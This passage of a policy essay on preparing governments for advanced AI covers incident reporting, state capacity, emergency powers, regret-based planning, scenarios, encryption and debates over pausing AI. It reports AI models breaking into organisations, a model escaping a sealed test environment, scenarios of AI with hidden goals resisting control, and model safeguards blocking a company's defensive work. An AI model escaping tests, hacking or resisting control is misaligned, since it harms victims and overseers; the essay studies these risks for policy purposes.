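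Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving internal models, and that the damage at Hugging Face was probably too small to trigger the state laws. A wider definition of an incident would help. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require a developer to explain to the government why its model does not endanger national security, and would count any event that weakens that explanation as an incident. A model's escape from a sealed test environment would count even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. Officials would receive more reports of minor problems, but some would be early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that there were such warnings before the Hugging Face incident.

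The European Commission has gone furthest. In October its AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

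The Commission may not have the power to do much more. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests, so lawyers dispute whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the EU's rules will not cover the stage at which these models did their damage, and legislators should amend the exemption.

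### Staff, and AI for the staff

Someone in government has to understand such reports. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) puts the annual budget of CAISI, the American government's testing body, at about $10 million, and that of AISI, its British counterpart, at about $88 million. Three think tanks have recommended between $59 million and $100 million for CAISI.

The US government is losing staff. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. Figures from one important agency support this argument. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects federal networks and helps hospitals and power companies defend theirs, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

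More staff may not be enough if the attackers have AI and the officials do not. *The AI Adoption Gap*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a government that adopts AI much more slowly than companies do will be unable to respond to the dangers AI creates or to oversee the people who control it. In the hospital attack, an analyst reading the logs of 60 hospitals one at a time would not finish by Monday, while a good model could find the common pattern in minutes.

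Forethought also warns against adopting AI in a hurry, especially during a crisis, because officials could install unsafe systems or ones that let an outsider influence the government's decisions. Its recommendations include hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement, modernising government data and preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow. The emergency teams are the quickest to arrange, but many of the experts would come from AI companies, so a government should agree in advance who may investigate those companies.

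A government that uses AI also has to worry about losing access to it. Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it looked like hacking. According to Fortune (2026), the company had to switch to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Covino and colleagues suggest giving agencies and operators of critical infrastructure special access to models that can do this work.

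*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two best models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days during the forced withdrawal in June. Special access would not have helped. If British hospitals had relied on one of those models to detect attacks, a decision in Washington could have left the hospitals exposed. For emergency work, a government should have models from at least two companies, plus an open-weight model on its own computers, even if that one is less capable. Staff should also practise working without AI.

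### Protection whatever the source

Some measures protect people whether or not AI caused the problem. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known framework for this approach. It examines how society could reduce the harm from an AI ability that is already available, whereas most AI policy tries to change which systems companies build or who can use them. Society can make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop the attempt from succeeding, or reduce the damage afterwards. The paper draws a comparison with climate policy, in which restrictions on AI models are like cutting emissions and adaptation is like building flood defences.

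They also proposed a three-step cycle to repeat for each new ability: assess what it could do, work out possible responses, and carry them out. Governments are fairly good at the first two steps, which produce reports. The third costs more and usually falls to someone else, such as a hospital trust that also has to pay for building repairs.

Patching is the most obvious example. About two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the attack used, but many hospitals did not install it. In 2025 the National Audit Office reported that 58 critical government computer systems had serious security gaps, and that departments were running at least 228 outdated systems. Fixing these weaknesses would also help against AI. The Claude models that broke into three organisations used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and AISI's main advice to businesses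 after its own incident was to get the basics of cyber security right. Some old hospital equipment cannot run new software, so it needs to be replaced or at least put on a separate network.

Governments can also require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses and toxins. This works equally well whether the buyer got the idea from AI or from a textbook. Many companies already screen orders, but a criminal will look for one that does not. Britain's screening guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. The United States had planned to make federally funded scientists buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the rules. The European Commission has proposed making screening compulsory.

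Screening software also needs regular updates. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, but a determined attacker may need only one order to get through.

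Essential services also need backup procedures for when everything else fails. A hospital can keep a copy of its records offline, agree with another laboratory to share emergency work, and run on paper for one morning a year. The drill would delay some appointments, but it would show managers, before an attack, which younger doctors have never ordered a blood test without a computer.

Public money for such work has grown since 2024, though little of it is specifically for adapting to AI. Britain announced £8.5 million in May 2024 for research on protecting society from AI's wider effects, and more than £210 million in January 2026 for cyber security across the public sector. Outside government, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for medical research and "AI resilience", but did not say how it would divide the money. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27%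 of climate finance goes to adaptation. There seems to be no similar figure for AI. A finance ministry could start by calculating one to see whether it is neglecting adaptation.

### Keeping emergency powers under control

A minister who can shut down a supplier's network or an AI model to stop an attack could also use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the government. Critics suspected something like this in June. Emergency powers also tend to last. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year through 2025.

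Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 has much stricter limits. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious harm, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. They cannot ban strikes, force people into military service or change the Human Rights Act. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid pandemic, when they asked Parliament for a separate law instead. Nobody knows how well the powers would work against an attack that spreads in hours.

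The cyber security bill also raises the problem of secret orders. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament could scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted for national security. The minister said yes, but Spencer returned to the subject two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). A sensible answer would be to show the full text to a small committee of MPs with security clearance, as Britain already does with much of its intelligence work.

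Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that such powers are useless as well as risky. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, it argues that restrictions cannot stop powerful AI from spreading. It also argues that limiting the best American models leaves defenders without the tools they need. But OpenAI could have switched off its own models in July if it had known what they were doing.

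A power to demand information is less dangerous than a power to shut things down, and it would have been more useful in most of the incidents of 2026. A government could therefore let a senior official demand a company's records or suspend a single account immediately, but require a minister's signature and a judge's review within days to withdraw a whole model. The Center for American Progress's proposals for published reasons and court review would fit this system. Before signing, the minister should find out who else depends on the model, because hospitals under attack may be using it to defend themselves.

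## Which measures are worth taking whatever happens to AI development?

Shutdown powers, grid connections and unemployment benefits all take money or political effort now, but their value depends partly on what happens to AI later. A government could prepare for the future it considers most likely, or it could test each measure against several futures and favour those that do reasonably well in most of them.

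### Planning without a forecast

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, distinguish risk, where people can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, from uncertainty, where they cannot estimate one or both. For example, we may know that AI helps with certain hacking tasks but not how many more attacks companies will suffer. Planners call uncertainty "deep" when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on what might happen.

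Preparing for one likely future can go wrong even when the forecast is fairly good. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that pandemic influenza topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. A pandemic did come, but it was Covid, and the preparations had not allowed for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

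In the early 2000s, researchers at RAND developed an alternative called robust decision making. Planners write down many futures, work out how a measure would perform in each, look for the futures in which it fails, and change the measure until it fails in fewer of them. Bank regulators do something similar in stress tests. They don't have to agree on how likely a deep recession is before asking whether a bank would survive one.

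Planners still have to choose which futures to consider, and a poor choice can distort the plan. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 disaster scenarios used to draw up an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist attacks.

### A worked example

Suppose a finance minister can afford only one of three measures. The table shows invented figures for each one's net benefit (benefits minus costs), in billions of pounds.

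| Measure | AI advances fast | AI slows by itself | Governments stop AI development | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better unemployment insurance | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Public subsidy for data-centre power | 11 | −2 | −5 | 11 |
| Capacity to monitor and halt training | 9 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Unemployment insurance helps most if AI displaces many workers, but it is also useful in an ordinary recession. A subsidy for power plants supports a booming industry if AI advances quickly, but leaves taxpayers with idle plants if AI development slows or is stopped. The capacity to monitor and halt training is valuable if a new model turns out to be dangerous, and also after a stop, to check for cheating. If AI slows by itself, this capacity is only just worth its cost.

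A no-regret measure has benefits that at least equal its costs in every future considered. Unemployment insurance and monitoring meet this standard, but the subsidy does not. Doing nothing also meets it, but only because it has no costs or benefits.

To choose between the two useful measures that pass, the minister can compare their regrets. A measure's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same future. Unemployment insurance has a regret of 3 in the fast future (11 − 8), 0 if AI slows and 5 after a stop (6 − 1), so its largest regret is 5. Under the *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the minister would choose the measure whose largest regret is smallest, which here is monitoring, at 2. Even a "no-regret" measure has some regret in this sense in any future where another measure would have done better.

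Doing nothing has a largest regret of 11, which occurs in the fast future. The subsidy has the same largest regret after a stop, so doing nothing is less cautious than it looks.

Suppose the minister also has a forecast that AI will advance fast with probability *p* and otherwise come to a stop. On average, the subsidy is then worth 11*p* − 5(1 − *p*), and monitoring is worth 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*). The subsidy does better only if *p* is more than 11/13, or about 85%. At 70%, monitoring is worth 8.1 and the subsidy 6.2. Two advisers who put the chance of fast progress at 40% and 80% could therefore disagree about the forecast and still agree to choose monitoring.

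### How far to trust the result

The answer depends on the numbers, and supporters of a measure have an incentive to exaggerate them. If the subsidy were worth 21 in the fast future instead of 11, the minimax regret rule would choose it, although it would still lose money in the other two futures. Small errors can matter too. If monitoring lost 1 when AI slowed, it would no longer be a no-regret measure, although its largest regret, 3, would still be lower than that of any other option.

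Soon after Savage proposed minimax regret, critics noticed that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option ranks first. Suppose an adviser suggests a fund to buy bankrupt data centres, and the fund would gain 6 if AI slowed and lose 10 in the other futures. The best result in the slow future rises from 2 to 6, which raises monitoring's largest regret to 6 but leaves that of unemployment insurance at 5. Unemployment insurance now ranks first, although neither measure has changed. If adding such an option changes the ranking, a minister should treat the two leading measures as roughly equal.

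A package of measures can also pass the no-regret test when one of its measures fails it. If the minister could afford all three measures and their effects simply added up, the package would be worth 28, 0 and 2. It would pass even though the subsidy loses money in two of the three futures. Without the subsidy, the package would be worth 17, 2 and 7. Legislators who vote on a large AI bill should therefore ask for its parts to be costed separately, at least where the parts can work independently.

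The no-regret test is stricter than the standard most people apply in ordinary life. People buy house insurance even though they lose money on it every year there isn't a fire. A government that took only no-regret measures would have no insurance against disasters that may never happen. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, uses the looser term "low-regret", which allows for measures that might turn out slightly worse than doing nothing.

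### Britain's five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials a set of scenarios to test their policies against. The office first produced such scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It picked five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 version uses six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

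| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Work | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Less than skilled people at open-ended tasks | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles | Defences mostly keep up |
| Open Frontier | Much the same, but open-weight models nearly match the best | Considerable displacement | Attackers generally have the advantage |
| Augmented Growth | Most tasks that a remote worker does | Some displacement, many new jobs | Allies share safety standards |
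| Transformation Economy | Most tasks that a remote worker does | Large-scale displacement of office workers | Systems generally safe |
| Take-Off | More than experts at almost all intellectual work | Widespread displacement | AI systems with hidden goals resist control |

The office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, and says the real future will contain elements of all of them. In each scenario, it assumes the British government does nothing new, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. It suggests each policy team ask what a scenario would mean for its area.

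Wage insurance, for example, would suit Slow Burn, in which displaced workers often take large pay cuts when they change careers. It would help much less in the Transformation Economy, where far more office workers would compete for the remaining comparable jobs. The Treasury would also find it harder to pay for there, since most of the profits go abroad. An official who tested the policy against only one of these scenarios would overestimate or underestimate its value.

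None of the five scenarios has governments stopping AI development, so officials who want to test a measure against a stop have to write a sixth. The slowest scenario, Slow Burn, may also be too slow. In it, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights", but in a December statement published by the NSA, American security agencies already credit the latest models with solving some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Progress could still slow down, but a department that treats Slow Burn as its cautious case should at least update what AI can do in it.

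### What a small pilot found

Scenarios describe what might happen, but not what each department would need to be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work this out in a pilot published in August 2026. They collected nearly 30 crisis scenarios of four kinds: AI systems escaping control, a person or group using AI to seize power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios they found most vivid, they set three either-or questions for each kind and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people had the AI capability involved, and whether the AI acted without human approval.

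They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as the ability to cut off an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions about each capability: whether it would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

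A government can rank capabilities by applying different rules to the same scores. A cautious government might count only capabilities with minor side effects, while another might count only those that nothing else could replace. Mengesha and colleagues compared five such rules, and most produced nearly the same ranking. Getting the right institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule.

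Coordination did well because it helps at least somewhat in many different crises. Four of the five rules count capabilities that are only partly effective, which makes their agreement less surprising. The fifth counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. A government that wants to be useful in most crises would therefore start with coordination, unless it most fears the few that coordination cannot resolve, in which case it would start with the means to shut systems down.

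The pilot is weak evidence of which capabilities matter most. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so itself rather than asking a panel of outside experts. If someone else had chosen the 13, the ranking might have been different. The team's "no-regret" rule is also looser than the usual definition, because it counts the share of scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects and does not compare benefits with costs in money. Mengesha and colleagues say the ranking is tentative and the method is their main result. A full version would take thousands of judgements, which is feasible for a government but not for a small research team.

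In some of the loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. This finding still deserves a follow-up, because if a larger study confirms it, testing measures one at a time will undervalue some of them. For example, the power to order a halt to training and the staff to find out who is training would each achieve little alone.

### Encryption: a precaution against something else

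The move to post-quantum cryptography shows how a measure can be useful in a future its planners did not have in mind. Much of the internet's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers in an instant, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to find those primes from their product. A large quantum computer could do it quickly, so in 2016 the American standards agency, NIST, began a public competition to find replacements. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

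Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break such encryption, so governments set distant deadlines. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish switching by 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

Weaknesses discovered with AI are another reason to switch to the new standards. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The new standards use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. The companies brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. They have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Three days before the announcement, the NSA and two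 other American agencies had said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to this encryption.

Eight years of work before 2024 meant that replacements for the old encryption were ready when companies needed them. Switching early also protects data that spies are already copying in the hope of reading it later, a practice the NSA warned about, according to Matishak and Martin. The switch would still be worth making if AI development stopped tomorrow, because the weaknesses would remain and physicists would go on building quantum computers. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal systems, excluding those for national security, would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. Much of that money would be wasted if nobody ever learned to break the old encryption, but that outcome now looks less likely.

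This was partly luck, since nobody chose the new mathematics with AI in mind. Two of the first three standards rely on structures called lattices. Shortly before the December announcement, Anthropic published separate research that it says lowers "long-term confidence in structured lattices". The research has no practical effect on today's systems, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. But AI has already weakened one of the newer designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no live system was using.

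*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness depends more on agility, the ability to change encryption easily, than on faith in any one algorithm. A bank with agile systems can replace its encryption through a software update, while one whose encryption is built into thousands of card readers may have to replace the readers. Governments should therefore require that the equipment they buy use encryption they can change later. This would help whether the next threat to encryption comes from a quantum computer, an AI model or a human researcher.

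### Sorting the agenda

Nobody has reliable net-benefit figures for most of the agenda, so sorting the measures takes judgement. The table compares how they would do if AI development advanced fast, slowed on its own or stopped. Robust measures would probably be worth their cost in all three cases.

| Area | Robust | Dependent on the future | Harmful in some futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Reporting of power and water use; permits for on-site turbines; minimum charges for reserved grid capacity | Power lines built to match forecasts of AI demand | Public subsidies for data-centre power |
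| Work | Better hiring data; fast payment systems; benefits for people with no work history | Wage insurance; subsidised junior jobs; a public fund of AI shares | Large permanent cash payments promised before the money exists |
| Participation | Early publication of plans and figures; a permanent citizens' assembly | A global assembly on the pace of AI | A binding vote that nobody can reopen for years |
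| Safeguards | Protection of model weights; incident reporting; whistleblower protection | Licensed testing of every new frontier model | Broad restrictions on open-weight models |
| State capacity | Software repairs, backups and drills; DNA screening; replaceable encryption | Capacity to monitor and halt training | Shutdown powers without court review; reliance on one AI supplier |

Some of the robust measures are worth more if AI falls short of expectations. Ohio's minimum charge for data centres, for example, changes little if they use the grid capacity they reserved. But if the data centres are never built, the charge makes developers cover the cost of the idle power lines, which households would otherwise bear. Regulators should also ask for a deposit, since a bankrupt developer cannot pay.

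Protecting model weights may matter most after a ban on AI development, because a thief could secretly go on training a stolen model while everyone else obeyed the ban. Whistleblowers would also become more valuable, because a company that broke the ban would try to hide it.

The most robust employment measures help people regardless of why they lack jobs, whereas subsidised junior posts work best in a temporary slump. A public fund of AI shares would be reasonable insurance, because it would grow fastest if AI companies did well, which is probably also when AI would displace the most workers. But if governments stopped AI development, the shares could collapse while existing models continued to replace people, so a fund that held shares in many industries would be safer.

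The value of licensed testing depends on companies continuing to develop new models. If development stopped, some evaluators could check that companies were complying, but others would have little to do. The capacity to monitor and halt training is nearly robust. In the invented example, it only broke even in the slow future, where a real programme might cost slightly more than it was worth. A government might reasonably accept that loss as insurance. It could also design the more expensive measures whose value depends on how AI develops now, and agree in advance what would trigger them.

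The most worrying of the potentially harmful measures are those that a government cannot easily undo. A power plant, for example, lasts for decades, whereas officials can reassign inspectors within a month. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly recommends that public bodies classify each of their uses of AI partly by how reversible a mistake would be. Xavier's framework is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, although nobody has tested it in practice.

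It is less clear that restrictions on open-weight models are worth adopting whatever happens. If governments stopped AI development, they would probably need such restrictions, since anyone could download a model and continue training it. If AI advanced fast, restrictions might delay criminals by a few months, but they would also take away models that defenders use, such as the one Hugging Face turned to in July. If AI slowed by itself, defenders would still lose those models, and the delay would matter less. In that case, a narrow rule for models with a demonstrated dangerous ability would do less harm than a general ban.

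On defence, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes. It recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than racing to build advanced AI or restricting progress towards it. Making the industry more resilient looks worthwhile however AI develops. Countermeasures are riskier, because a rival that sees its weapons losing their value may build more of them or feel pressure to use them early.

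Officials also cannot know who will govern in the future. If they test a power to shut down AI systems only against faster and slower AI progress, they will miss the danger that a later minister abuses it. At least one of their scenarios should therefore include a government they would not trust with that power.

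## Does preparing require a decision on whether AI should continue or stop?

Offline backups for hospitals and benefits for people with no work history would be worth having whether AI development speeds up, slows down or stops. A government could therefore start on them now and debate the future of AI later. However, preparing might influence that debate, for instance by making fast development look safer than it is, or it might take up time needed to decide whether development should continue.

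### What people want to happen

Kapoor and colleagues would put most of the effort into institutions. In November they announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a new research organisation that will study how society and its institutions can adapt to advanced AI. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will overcome every obstacle in society. This assumption leads the critics to look for safety mainly in slower progress. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

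wolajacy (2026) makes a bolder case for continuing in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The essay argues that AI progress depends on steady improvement in chips and a surge of investment. Because investors follow momentum, a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", in which investment dries up and AI advances only as fast as chips do. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, presumably because people would keep dying of disease and old age.

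Katja Grace, who led a 2023 survey of AI researchers' forecasts, finds the fear of a permanent halt hard to understand. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares it to refusing to let anyone put you out when you are on fire, in case you can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. Grace thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation, so a clumsy rule that slows AI by accident does comparatively little harm.

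Each has a historical precedent. The US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in October 2014, and lifted the halt in December 2017. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs and slow growth in electricity demand explain much of that gap, which fits wolajacy's point that a technology can stall because investors lose interest.

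Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be exempt. A pause with no date for resuming is a stop, though only for the largest runs. On a panel with Hendrycks, Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, said that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That objection is stronger against a ban on all training than against Hendrycks's proposal, because the biggest runs need tens of thousands of chips for months and are hard to hide. But as training methods improved, inspectors would have to look at smaller and smaller sites.

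Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, would like a pause but doubts it will happen. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments, then a pause among the companies that take safety most seriously. If neither happens, his "Plan C" is for those companies to stay ahead of less careful rivals and use the lead to make their AI safer. He therefore opposes asking one company or country to stop regardless of what the others do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop alone and start again if nobody followed.

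### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to decide the question by law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, published on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make AI more advanced.

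The new department would watch frontier models for dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means a court would dissolve them.

The bill covers more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches human performance artificial general intelligence. The bill also bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design a biological weapon.

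One of those traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason is a libertarian magazine and could be expected to oppose the bill, but the wording supports it on this point. A court could well find that the bill outlaws models already on sale. The prison terms apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

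Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind support the bill, but thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Many more industry employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter that asked only for ways to control the speed of development. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

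Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new AI agency and perhaps even a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that covers only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might vote for it.

### The case for preparing without deciding

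A government that waits for agreement on whether AI should continue or stop might never start preparing. The case for preparing without that agreement rests on three claims: some measures are good whatever happens to AI, taking them does not make the wrong decision about AI more likely, and they leave enough money and attention for making the decision.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how people can agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons for it. People may all support a law to protect an endangered species, for example, although one believes that nature has value in itself, another worries about the ecosystem, and a third hopes the species will yield a medicine. Sunstein thought courts and legislatures depend on such agreements, partly because the side that loses a decision doesn't also have its whole view of the world rejected.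 But such an agreement can still be a mistake, and it may collapse when a new case forces everyone to go back to their reasons.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). At the time, some researchers cared most about existing harms, such as biased algorithms and facial recognition, while others cared most about much more advanced future AI. Stix and Maas suggested that the two groups work together on selected policies while each kept its own view of what mattered most.

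This approach is harder to apply to a dispute over whether to stop AI development. A government can act against biased algorithms and future dangers at the same time, but it cannot both allow and forbid the same training run. An incompletely theorized agreement can therefore cover only measures that leave that choice open.

More of these measures exist than the public argument suggests. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brings together three people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects much slower change. They agree that companies should be more open about their models, that governments need people who can follow what the industry is doing, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agree that a secret burst of AI-driven research inside one company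 would be dangerous.

Their shared forecasts have held up less well. The joint statement predicted that AI would keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, but the *AI 2027* side now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Both sides still want better measurements of how far AI has automated AI research. Kapoor's new organisation plans to make them, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on them. This is fairly good evidence that the two sides can still agree on measures when their expectations diverge.

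The two sides still disagree on the larger question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic" because the group expects AI to improve itself until arguments about its limits no longer apply. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground is so hard to find.

### When the reasons affect the details

Some measures are plainly good whether or not AI development should continue. The clearest example is a hospital's offline backup of its records, which the hospital should update just as often either way.

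A public record of who owns large clusters of AI chips is harder to agree on. People who want AI to continue might support it to help police find stolen chips and utilities plan the grid. Supporters of a ban might want it to help inspectors find illegal training. Both could vote to create the record and then disagree about how small a cluster to include, who may read the entries, and whether an inspector may enter a building without a warrant. The ban's supporters would want the law to include inspectors' powers from the start, while the other side would want to leave them out.

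Legislators can often avoid this by passing the part that everyone needs and leaving the rest for later. A record of the largest computing clusters would be useful by itself, but inspectors without legal powers would not. Where a measure works only in the form that one side wants, legislators need to decide the larger question first, at least for that measure.

### Does preparing make continuing look safe?

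People have had the same argument about climate policy for more than thirty years. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore, later US vice-president, wrote that believing we can adapt to almost anything is "a kind of laziness". Many campaigners agreed, fearing that plans for sea walls would reduce the pressure to cut emissions, so for years adaptation got little attention or money. In *The Future* (2013), Gore wrote that he had been wrong and that governments should have pursued both adaptation and emissions cuts. By then the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1990. Nobody knows what would have happened if governments had adapted earlier, but neglecting adaptation had clearly not produced the cuts campaigners wanted.

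Psychologists have found that hearing about adaptation to climate change mostly does not reduce people's interest in cutting emissions. In *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings* (2016), Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh gave 800 people in Britain a text about either adapting to climate change or limiting it, and found no overall difference in their support for limiting it. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues had reached a similar result in the United States in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015). In New Zealand, *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate* (2014), by Evans, Milfont and Lawrence, found that thinking about local adaptation made people more willing to cut emissions, the opposite of what campaigners had feared. The study suggests that planning for a flood can make the danger feel more real.

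But an easy measure can weaken support for a harder one if people think it solves the problem. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein showed this in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). They told some participants about a carbon tax, and others about both the tax and a plan to sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The second group was less likely to support the tax. The difference disappeared when the researchers explained how little the electricity plan would achieve.

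A minister who announces hospital backups should therefore also say that the backups would help after a cyberattack, but not if an AI system escaped human control and nobody could stop it.

These experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read something. We cannot infer from them how legislators behave over ten years, and climate change happens much more slowly than AI is developing. The experiments also did not measure what people do once they feel protected. The geographer Gilbert White observed in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that flood defences encouraged people to build on low land, so the damage was worse when a defence failed. A bank with a good emergency plan might similarly let AI agents handle more of its payments. Regulators could limit this by checking how much an organisation has handed over to AI, as well as whether it has a plan.

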